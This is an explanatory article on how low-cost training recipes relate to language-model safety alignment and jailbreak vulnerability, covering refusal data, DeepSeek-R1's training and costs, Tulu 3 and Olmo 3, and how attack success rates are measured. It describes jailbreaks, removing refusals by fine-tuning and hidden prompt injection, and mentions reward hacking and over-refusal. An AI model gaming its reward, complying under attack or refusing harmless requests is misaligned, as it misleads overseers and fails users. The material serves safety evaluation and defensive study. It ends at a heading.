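# Low-cost language model training, safety alignment and jailbreak vulnerability

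## What a training recipe, safety alignment and a jailbreak are

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it in several stages, and the data, stages and settings make up its training recipe. Safety alignment is the part of the recipe that teaches the assistant to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the assistant comply with a harmful request despite this training.

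A leading system costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Some developers use recipes that cost a small fraction of that, and several of their models have proved easy to jailbreak. The question of whether cheap recipes are to blame became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model with a very low reported training cost. Within weeks, researchers at the network company Cisco published a jailbreak test in which R1 did badly.

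### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open-source language models, reports pretraining some of them on about 22 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes as "knowledge without behavior". A base model can continue almost any text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it has no settled way of responding to a person.

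All later training counts as post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, for which the developer collects prompts together with the answers that the model should give. The objective hardly changes. For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target, given everything before it. The model becomes more likely to produce answers that look like the examples. It gains little new ability in the process: in the account of *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats what pretraining has already put there.

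In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers rather than learning from target answers. A scoring rule R gives each answer a number, and training raises the expected score. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where R comes from.

One source is human preference. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then uses it to score the assistant's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this sequence, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT, as its example of a training pipeline. A cheaper alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Preferences can cover anything people can compare, including tone and safety.

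Scores can also come from a program that compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the answer key, or runs the model's code to see whether it passes tests. Developers use these automatic checks to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The checks don't measure harm, so a correct solution scores the same whether or not the model would also answer a dangerous question.

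Training on checkable answers may also teach a model less than expected. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of each response from the base model Olmo-3-7B, without changing its weights. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning was therefore to make the model use an existing way of answering more often. The comparison covers only two models on mathematics and coding, so the finding may not apply to every skill, but it is consistent with the stronger claim in *What Broke & Why* that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

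Distillation is a shortcut through these stages in which the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, it is supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote. It can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. The student imitates what the examples show, and if they are all worked maths solutions, they contain none of the teacher's refusals, even if the teacher reliably refuses harmful requests.

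Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so later training can change behavior learned earlier. In a harmless example from *K2-Horizon*, extensive training on long tasks made the family's small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and the developers added a brief preference stage to correct this. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train for reasoning or agent work with checkable rewards often skip preference tuning. This removes one of the usual stages for safety alignment, though not the only one.

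### What safety alignment adds

The simplest form of safety alignment changes the data for supervised fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the training set as D = D_general ∪ D_safe, where D_general pairs ordinary prompts with ordinary answers and D_safe pairs harmful prompts with refusals, which are answers that decline the request. The examples in D_safe are called refusal data. The loss is the one given above. For example, a harmful prompt might ask how to read a flatmate's private messages without the flatmate noticing. The target answer would decline, say that this invades the flatmate's privacy, and offer help with raising the underlying worry in conversation.

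Preference comparisons can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and they can correct a model that refuses too much. For example, Lu and colleagues use a harmless prompt about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Suppose one answer gives the command and the other declines because the request mentions killing. The person comparing them marks the helpful answer as better, and training moves the model towards it. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal, and training on refusals alone makes it more likely.

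The reason lies in how training on one prompt spills over to others. If the developer trains the model to give answer y to prompt x, the probability of y also changes for a different prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a measure K of how similar the model's internal workings make the two prompts:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Nobody can list every harmful request in advance, so safety alignment depends on refusals extending from the training examples to similar requests. This also makes the model refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It suggests that refusals will be weakest for harmful requests that least resemble the training examples.

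Safety alignment can begin before post-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduces *RefuseWeb*, a dataset of harmful web texts rewritten as dialogues in which the assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user and briefly explains why it is inappropriate. These dialogues go into the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds regular safety reflection into pretraining and finds that, before any supervised fine-tuning, the resulting base models are harder to attack. A recipe may therefore include safety training even if its post-training stage has none.

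Most base models have had no deliberate safety alignment. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) draws the usual contrast, in which the post-trained model declines a harmful request and its base model might not. But base models do refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) put 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the answers with a stock refusal phrase at the start. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used different models and requests and found refusal rates from 16% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Llama-3-8B.

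It is not entirely clear why base models refuse harmful requests at all. A base model continues text, and a refusal is a plausible continuation after an assistant receives a harmful instruction. ChatGPT transcripts have probably leaked into newer pretraining data, and some developers deliberately add instruction examples. Neither source explains LLaMA 1, which Meta trained on text from before ChatGPT's release and which still refused about half the requests, often by claiming not to understand them. The behaviour is also unstable, which matters more here than its cause. In a further test reported in the discussion under *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, the older base model Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format and 100% once a short text introduced it as a helpful, polite assistant. A tendency that depends this much on framing is not a safeguard, so post-training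 has to strengthen it and make it hold across wordings.

### Jailbreaks and what resembles them

NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The attacker is the user, who only needs to be able to send text to the model. The definition applies only to models that have restrictions, which is easy to overlook when discussing low-cost models.

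A plain harmful request is made directly, with no attempt to get around a refusal. If a model answers it, that is not a jailbreak, because there was no refusal to overcome. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, distinguishes the two cases by testing each model under normal conditions and again under attack, then reporting the difference between the two safety scores. MLCommons explains that testers need prompts that models normally refuse before they can say a jailbreak has succeeded. A model that scores poorly in both conditions has a different problem from one that refuses plain requests but answers harmful ones under attack.

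An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone with the parameters can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This requires control of the model itself, whereas a jailbreak requires only access to its input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open release makes safeguards easier to remove and leaves the developer unable to recall the model. Both consequences also apply to expensive open-weight models, so the removal of a cheap model's refusals is little evidence of how well its developer trained them.

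Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, is an attack on models that read e-mails, websites or code repositories while carrying out a task. An attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, gives stealing the user's sensitive data and running malicious code as typical aims. The user is often the victim, and may have made a harmless request, such as for a summary of the morning's mail. A model that refuses every harmful question could still follow hidden instructions, so a high hijacking rate is weak evidence about whether a model refuses harmful questions.

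### Three possible causes

A low training budget might by itself make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A small or briefly trained model may be worse at recognising the real purpose of a disguised request, regardless of the refusals it was trained on. A low budget could also make jailbreaks less effective, because a weak model may not understand the disguised request well enough to answer it.

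Alternatively, the recipe may contain little or no safety training. Money then matters only indirectly, because a developer with limited funds may spend them on maths and code and leave refusal training for later or for someone else. A well-funded developer who left out refusal data would get the same result.

The model may also have once refused well, before low-cost capability training weakened its refusals. Many low-cost recipes start from a model that another company has already aligned, then continue with distillation or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Because that training rewards answering but never declining, refusals could fade as a side effect, much as looping appeared in the small K2-Horizon models.

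These explanations make different predictions, and the most informative case is a cheap model whose developer did supply plenty of refusal data.

| Possible cause | A cheap model with ample refusal data | Where else the weakness should appear | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget in itself | Stays easy to jailbreak | In other models with a similar budget, whatever their recipe | More computing power or a larger model |
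| Little or no safety training | Resists about as well as an expensive model with the same refusal data | In expensive models without refusal data, and in answers to plain harmful requests | Add refusal data |
| Capability training that wears refusals away | Resists if the refusal data comes during or after the capability training, and perhaps not if it comes before | In a drop in refusals between the starting model and the finished one, at any price | Mix refusal data into the capability training, or repeat safety alignment afterwards |

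More than one of these causes may affect the same model. A developer could start from a model with little safety training, weaken its effect further, and add no more. Comparing released models is a poor way to separate the causes, because the models differ in size, data, budget and recipe all at once, and their developers often do not publish the details. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of refusal data affects over-refusal, tested several companies' official chat models but could not determine what had produced their refusal behaviour, because the alignment data were proprietary. Its main analysis used base models, whose further training the researchers could control. The clearest evidence on low-cost recipes should come from similar experiments that change only the refusal data and keep the starting model and capability training fixed.

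## Finding the safety training in a recipe and pricing it

The simplest explanation for a cheap model that answers harmful requests is that nobody trained it to refuse them. Checking this requires looking for safety work in the developer's technical report, then estimating how much of the budget went to it. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Two of the earliest cheap recipes are easy to judge because their developers said the safety work was missing.

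### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, an assistant that cost less than $600 to train (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started from Meta's base model LLaMA 7B. They took 175 instructions with human-written answers and prompted an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate more in the same style. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for the resulting 52,000 instructions with answers. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs (the processors used for training) and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

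The authors restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because they had "not designed adequate safety measures". They put a content filter on the public demo and watermarked its outputs so that others could detect them. Neither measure was part of the model, and the authors acknowledged that people could bypass both by running the weights or training their own copy. They later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters.

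Within weeks, a group of students and academics at several universities released Vicuna, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version and $140 for the 7-billion one. The group saved money by renting spare cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at short notice. Like the Stanford group, it warned that it had not done enough to guarantee safety, and it put a moderation filter on the demo but not in the model.

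Alpaca and Vicuna are good examples of recipes without deliberate safety training, but Vicuna probably learned from some refusals, since ChatGPT would have declined some of the requests in Vicuna's training conversations. LMSYS doesn't say how many refusals there were, and it may have removed harmful requests together with ChatGPT's refusals when it filtered out "inappropriate" conversations.

Neither price includes the base model. LMSYS lists 82,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) for pretraining LLaMA 7B. At $2 per GPU-hour, a common assumption in later reports, pretraining would cost $164,000, more than 270 times the cost of Alpaca.

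### Where to look in a technical report

Few developers are as direct about safety work as the Alpaca and Vicuna groups. In most reports, a reader has to look for safety work in five places and can easily mistake something else for it in each one.

| Part of the recipe | Evidence of safety work | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Kinds of harmful text removed or rewritten, and how much | Filters for quality, duplicates or overlap with test questions |
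| Supervised fine-tuning | Number of harmful prompts with safe answers, and their share of all examples | A large "general" or "chat" category with no breakdown |
| Preference training and reinforcement learning | A score for harm, the number of prompts it covers, and how long it was in use | A score for helpfulness or correct answers |
| Adversarial testing before release | Dates, model version, and results for both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks | Benchmark results from after the release |
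| Service filter | Separate results with and without the filter | Scores for the company's hosted service alone |

Later training can weaken refusals a model learned earlier, so readers of a report need to know where the safety examples came in the training sequence as well as how many there were.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful case because its developer disclosed an unusual amount about it. The company published its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

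The recipe starts from DeepSeek's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek says it removed pretraining text that overlapped with test questions, including about six million mathematics texts. This filtering protects the benchmark scores but is not a safety measure.

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The training used simple rules to reward correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used it as a source of examples for R1.

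**Cold-start data.** R1's training began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of long worked solutions. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek selected for correct solutions to reasoning problems, so this data probably didn't teach the model to refuse anything.

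**First reinforcement learning stage.** DeepSeek then trained the model on problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For example, if a correct answer to a maths problem earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. A refusal would count as wrong. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, but nothing in this stage measured harm.

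**Fine-tuning on mixed data.** DeepSeek next used the trained model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 others, and went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base to fine-tune it on the whole set. The first reinforcement learning stage therefore affected the released R1 only through the examples that the trained model wrote. Of the 804,745 examples, 395,285 are mathematics, 211,129 code, 10,124 science and 10,395 logic. The remaining 177,812 are "general", which covers tasks such as writing, role-playing and factual questions. There is no safety category, so any refusals would be in the general data, part of which DeepSeek reused from the fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model.

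The documented safety training took place in the **second reinforcement learning stage**. Automatic checks still scored the reasoning problems, while two reward models scored answers to general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer. The safety model also scored the reasoning before it, so a harmful chain of thought could lower the score even if the final answer was harmless. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It then trained R1 on 12,000 questions about harmlessness, compared with 66,000 about helpfulness and at least 80,000 reasoning problems.

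The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards, including the safety reward, only in the last 400. It limited their use because longer training against reward models can lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wants. DeepSeek had seen this with its helpfulness reward model, where the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

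This is a sensible reason to limit the helpfulness reward, but a weaker reason to limit the safety reward. A model could exploit a safety reward too, most simply by refusing everything, but DeepSeek's example concerns helpfulness and does not show that 400 steps was the most safety training R1 could take. Adding more refusal examples to the fine-tuning data would have avoided the problem, because supervised fine-tuning has no reward model to exploit. It might also have given the later safety reward more refusals to strengthen.

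There is evidence that the safety reward changed the model's behavior, though not necessarily as intended. R1 scored 63.7% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, and DeepSeek reports that it could have scored over 70% without safety training, which made it decline some of the questions. Declining questions on a test of factual knowledge looks like over-refusal.

The six smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 received even less safety training. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Their refusals could come only from the general examples in that set and from the starting models' existing behavior. Five of the six started from base models, and the sixth from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. People often call all of these models "R1", but a finding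 about the safety reward in the full model does not apply to the distilled ones.

The longer report covers tests on six public safety benchmarks, 1,120 of DeepSeek's own questions, translations into 50 languages and a set of jailbreaks. DeepSeek collected some of the public benchmark results in April 2025, three months after releasing the model. The tests tell us something about how R1 behaves, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek tested it adversarially before release. DeepSeek also reports results with and without its service filter, but only the unfiltered results apply to someone who downloads the weights.

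### What an omission does and does not prove

The January version of the report described the safety reward in a few sentences, with no number of examples and no safety benchmarks. DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety after peer reviewers commented on the paper, Scientific American reports. The 106,000 labelled prompts had been used to train a model that was already public by then, so DeepSeek had done this safety work but left the details out of the January version, from which a reader could easily have concluded that it had done almost nothing.

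The missing safety category in the fine-tuning data calls for the same caution, because it shows only that DeepSeek did not count safety examples separately. The 177,812 general examples probably included some refusals, since some of them came from the data for an existing chat model.

If a long report never mentions safety work, that is some evidence against a large effort, because developers usually want credit for it. A plain statement like the one about Alpaca is much stronger evidence. For anything in between, it seems best to treat the amount of safety training as unknown and test the model directly on plain harmful requests. A low refusal rate would confirm a problem but not show its cause. Finding the cause requires the training data or intermediate versions of the model, and DeepSeek has not released the data.

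Even the peer-reviewed version has gaps. A commentary on Springer Nature Communities objects that it gives detailed counts of the maths and code problems but not the source of the data, and that its safety tests are all static, whereas real attackers adapt. Both criticisms seem fair. But the most important missing number for judging the recipe is how many of the general fine-tuning examples were refusals.

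### What the quoted cost includes

DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. At its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. More than two thirds of this went to R1-Zero, the experimental model, and the R1 phase cost only $82,000.

These figures give a rough ceiling on the computing cost of the safety training. Suppose that all 41,000 hours of the R1 phase went on the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, and that every step cost the same. The 400 steps with preference rewards would then have taken

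41,000 × 400 / 1,700 ≈ 9,600 GPU-hours

or about $19,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the R1 phase also had to cover the earlier training stages. The $19,000 also includes helpfulness training. Harmlessness questions made up 12,000 of the 78,000 general questions, or about 15%, so a proportional share would be about $3,000. This last number is only a guess, as DeepSeek does not report how often each kind of question appeared in those steps.

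The computing time for safety training was cheap, but labelling the 106,000 prompts for the safety reward model may not have been. DeepSeek's cost table has no entry for this labelling. At an assumed $1 per label, it would have cost $106,000, more than the entire R1 phase, though it could have cost far less if a language model did most of it.

The $294,000 also excludes the cost of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was roughly another $6 million according to Scientific American. The $19,000 is about 0.3% of the combined total. The table also omits salaries and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different type of GPU.

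*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a more inclusive figure for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9. The figure includes evaluation, trial runs with different settings, and time lost to crashes. It excludes the research on smaller models that produced the recipe. It also excludes a further 21 days of reinforcement learning for an updated version, which would add about $226,000.

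R1's $294,000 covers only post-training, while the Olmo 3 figure, about nine times as large, covers the entire model, so the two aren't directly comparable. Priced the same way, Olmo 3's nine days of post-training come to about $440,000, much closer to R1's figure.

R1 did have safety training, but there was little of it and it came late. The timing is not necessarily a weakness, because no capability training followed that could weaken the refusals. The small amount is more of a concern. Safety shared 400 steps with helpfulness, after two stages that rewarded or imitated correct solutions to reasoning problems. The budget does not explain this, since DeepSeek could have doubled those 400 steps for at most about $19,000, though reward hacking might have limited the benefit.

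### Recipes that document their safety data

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. It lists every fine-tuning dataset with its size. Three of them cover safety and other requests that a model should not simply carry out. These three contain 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts, about 12%. Not all of these are refusal data. Some prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and others contain false assumptions or ask for something the model cannot do. The researchers found that the harmless lookalikes helped prevent over-refusal.

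They also removed training prompts that overlapped heavily with their test questions, including 1.1% of one safety dataset and 0.7% of another. Otherwise, a high safety score could partly reflect memorised test questions.

They also retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data. Its average score over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its other skills barely changed: general knowledge went from 62.1 to 62.0, school maths from 76.2 to 76.9, and following precise instructions from 72.8 to 71.0. Since the starting model and the rest of the data stayed the same, removing the safety data likely caused the drop. This was only one run on one model, but an 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

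The remaining score of 74.7 shows that a model can do fairly well on safety tests without any dataset labelled "safety", probably because its base model already refuses some requests and because ordinary chat data contains refusals. This is another reason not to assume that a recipe without a safety category includes no safety training.

The safety data added very little to the computing cost. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 GPUs, or about $380 at $2 per GPU-hour. If safety examples were of average length, their 12% share cost about $45. Writing and collecting the examples cost more, but *Tulu 3* drew largely on existing public datasets.

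The institute went further with Olmo 3, its later model family, releasing the data and intermediate versions for every stage, which lets outsiders change the recipe themselves. For *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, researchers wanted Olmo 3's instruction data without its existing safety content. They removed every example derived from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset also used in Tülu 3. Because refusals can also appear in the rest of the data, they then removed every remaining answer that opened with one.

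Outsiders can also track how a model's safety changes during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in the training recipe, including the Instruct branch, which answers directly, and the Think branch, which reasons before answering. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

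| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the safety improvement over the base model. Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as the fine-tuned version. A developer who measured safety only after fine-tuning would have missed this increase. The Think versions did worse than the Instruct versions at each matching stage, but the two branches used different data and training objectives, so the comparison cannot show that learning to reason was the cause.

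## Measuring how easily a model is jailbroken

The unsafe rates for Olmo 3 depend on which requests the testers sent and which answers they counted as harmful. Jailbreak results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. These choices can change the result for the same model by tens of percentage points, so a figure such as "100% attack success" means little unless the testers report them.

### The procedure

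A full test has six steps:

1. Choose harmful requests that cover several kinds of harm and that a responsible developer would want a model to refuse.
2. Send each request plainly. This shows whether the model has refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.
3. Send the same requests with a fixed set of public jailbreaks. Every model gets identical inputs, which makes the comparison fair, but some developers may have trained their models against those inputs.
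4. Attack each model with methods that adapt to its answers. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that expert-guided attacks beat random search on every susceptible model.
5. Judge the answers, with people checking at least a sample.
6. Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.

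The system prompt, the service filter and the sampling settings should stay the same throughout.

Many testers take their requests from HarmBench, a public collection with 400 text requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models. Testing a model with only one attack can therefore make it look much safer, or much weaker, than testing it with other attacks would.

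### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. If the attacker makes N attempts at each of K requests, and s(i, j) is 1 when the judge counts attempt j at request i as a success and 0 otherwise, then

ASR@N = (1/K) Σᵢ max(s(i, 1), …, s(i, N))

When testers measure success per request, a request counts as jailbroken if any attempt at it succeeds. Some testers instead divide the number of successes by the number of attempts, as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) does. The two rates can differ greatly. If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 50 requests and succeeds once on each, the rate is 5% per attempt and 100% per request.

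More attempts raise the per-request rate even if the attack gets no better. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1%, this gives about 10% after 10 attempts, 39% after 50 and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first score came from choosing among 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, drawing 50 answers to each with increased randomness. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with a single answer per request.

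The success rate on a single attempt doesn't determine how fast the rate grows with repeated attempts. Suppose that every attempt on model A has a 10% chance of success, whatever the request, while model B always answers 10% of the requests and never answers the rest. Both score 10% on one attempt. After 50 attempts at each request, A's rate is 99.5% and B's is still 10%.

Something similar happens with real attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. They also derived a way to extrapolate from a small number of attempts n to a larger number N:

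ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how the success rate varies between requests. If α is 0.4 and the success rate is 50% after 100 attempts, the formula predicts about 80% after 1,000. In experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. This helps developers who can't afford a large test, but the estimate applies only to the attack, model, judge and requests used to fit it.

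### The Cisco test of January 2025

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known jailbreak test of a low-cost model on 31 January 2025. They ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, using 50 random requests from HarmBench. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most probable token at each step, so that others could reproduce the answers. They detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

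Cisco counted a request as jailbroken if the algorithm found any input that worked, but did not report how many inputs the algorithm tried. The rates therefore reflect success over many attempts and are not comparable with single-attempt rates from other tests.

| Model | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
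| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Press reports disagree about how often Claude was jailbroken in Cisco's test. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26%, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, which reproduces Cisco's chart, gives 36%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because ITPro also reports rates of 87.5% for cybercrime and about 26% for everything else. Those rates fit 7 of 8 cybercrime requests and 11 of the other 42, which makes 18 of 50, or 36%. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* wrongly says that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent" of harmful prompts, when it blocked 14%.

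The intervals show how much the rates could vary through the luck of which 50 requests Cisco drew. The usual error bar is based on √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 100%, as if 50 requests could prove that R1 never resists. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for small tests and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The table uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which they consider slightly too cautious. For R1, the lower limit L is the true rate at which 50 successes out of 50 would still happen 2.5% of the time:

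L⁵⁰ = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.93

The Wilson method gives the same limit to the nearest percentage point.

In this test, R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, but not clearly easier than Llama 3.1 405B, which was far more expensive to train. If Cisco used the same 50 requests for every model, a paired comparison is more sensitive than comparing intervals. R1 and Llama differed on only two requests, both of which Llama resisted. If two models were equally vulnerable, two differences would both favor the same model half the time, but seven would do so only 1.6% of the time. GPT-4o resisted seven requests that R1 answered, so the evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o is fairly good, even though their intervals overlap slightly.

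A larger sample narrows these intervals, and about 400 requests bring the margin down to five percentage points or less either way. In a later test of 15 models, Cisco used 2,006 single-turn prompts for each, so a measured rate of 2.7% has an interval of roughly 2% to 3.5%. But a large sample can't correct for a weak attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had that 2.7% rate when attackers sent one message and 24.7% when they could continue the conversation, and that the models ranked differently under the two kinds of attack.

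### Why the test could not identify a cause

Cisco suggested that the techniques that kept R1 cheap "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The techniques it named were reinforcement learning, distillation, and the use of a chain of thought to let the model check its own work. But ITPro points out that there was no direct evidence linking the training methods to the result.

Cisco compared R1 with other companies' models, which differ from it in too many ways to isolate a cause. To test the claim, it would have needed to compare R1 with a version of the same model trained without the low-cost methods. The test also included only one low-cost model. Two expensive models had rates of 86% and 96%, so a model can have a high rate without low-cost training.

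The results also fit poorly with parts of the explanation. OpenAI's o1-preview is also a reasoning model, and it had the lowest rate, so training a model to reason at length does not necessarily make it easy to jailbreak. Distillation is an even less likely cause of R1's vulnerability, because Cisco itself says DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1.

Cisco also published no results for plain requests. A 100% success rate for its attacks could mean that R1 refused almost nothing to begin with, or that the attacks overcame its refusals. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that R1 did refuse some requests. Without the service filter, it gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the company's 1,120 sensitive questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek used different questions and a different judge, so the gap between 25.2% and 100% does not measure how much the jailbreaks added.

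Cisco also doesn't say whether it ran R1 from the downloaded weights or through a hosted service, or whether any of the other models had filters. A filter can affect the results more than the model does. DeepSeek reports that R1's safety score on HarmBench (the share of safe answers) is 35.0% without its filter and 89.3% with it.

HarmBench offers somewhat better evidence on one possible cause, model size. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between size and resistance to jailbreaks, but large differences between families. Models in the same family usually share much of their training recipe, so this suggests that the recipe matters more than size and that a small model need not be vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about budget as a whole, which also covers the amount of data and the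 work on safety.

### How the choice of requests changes the result

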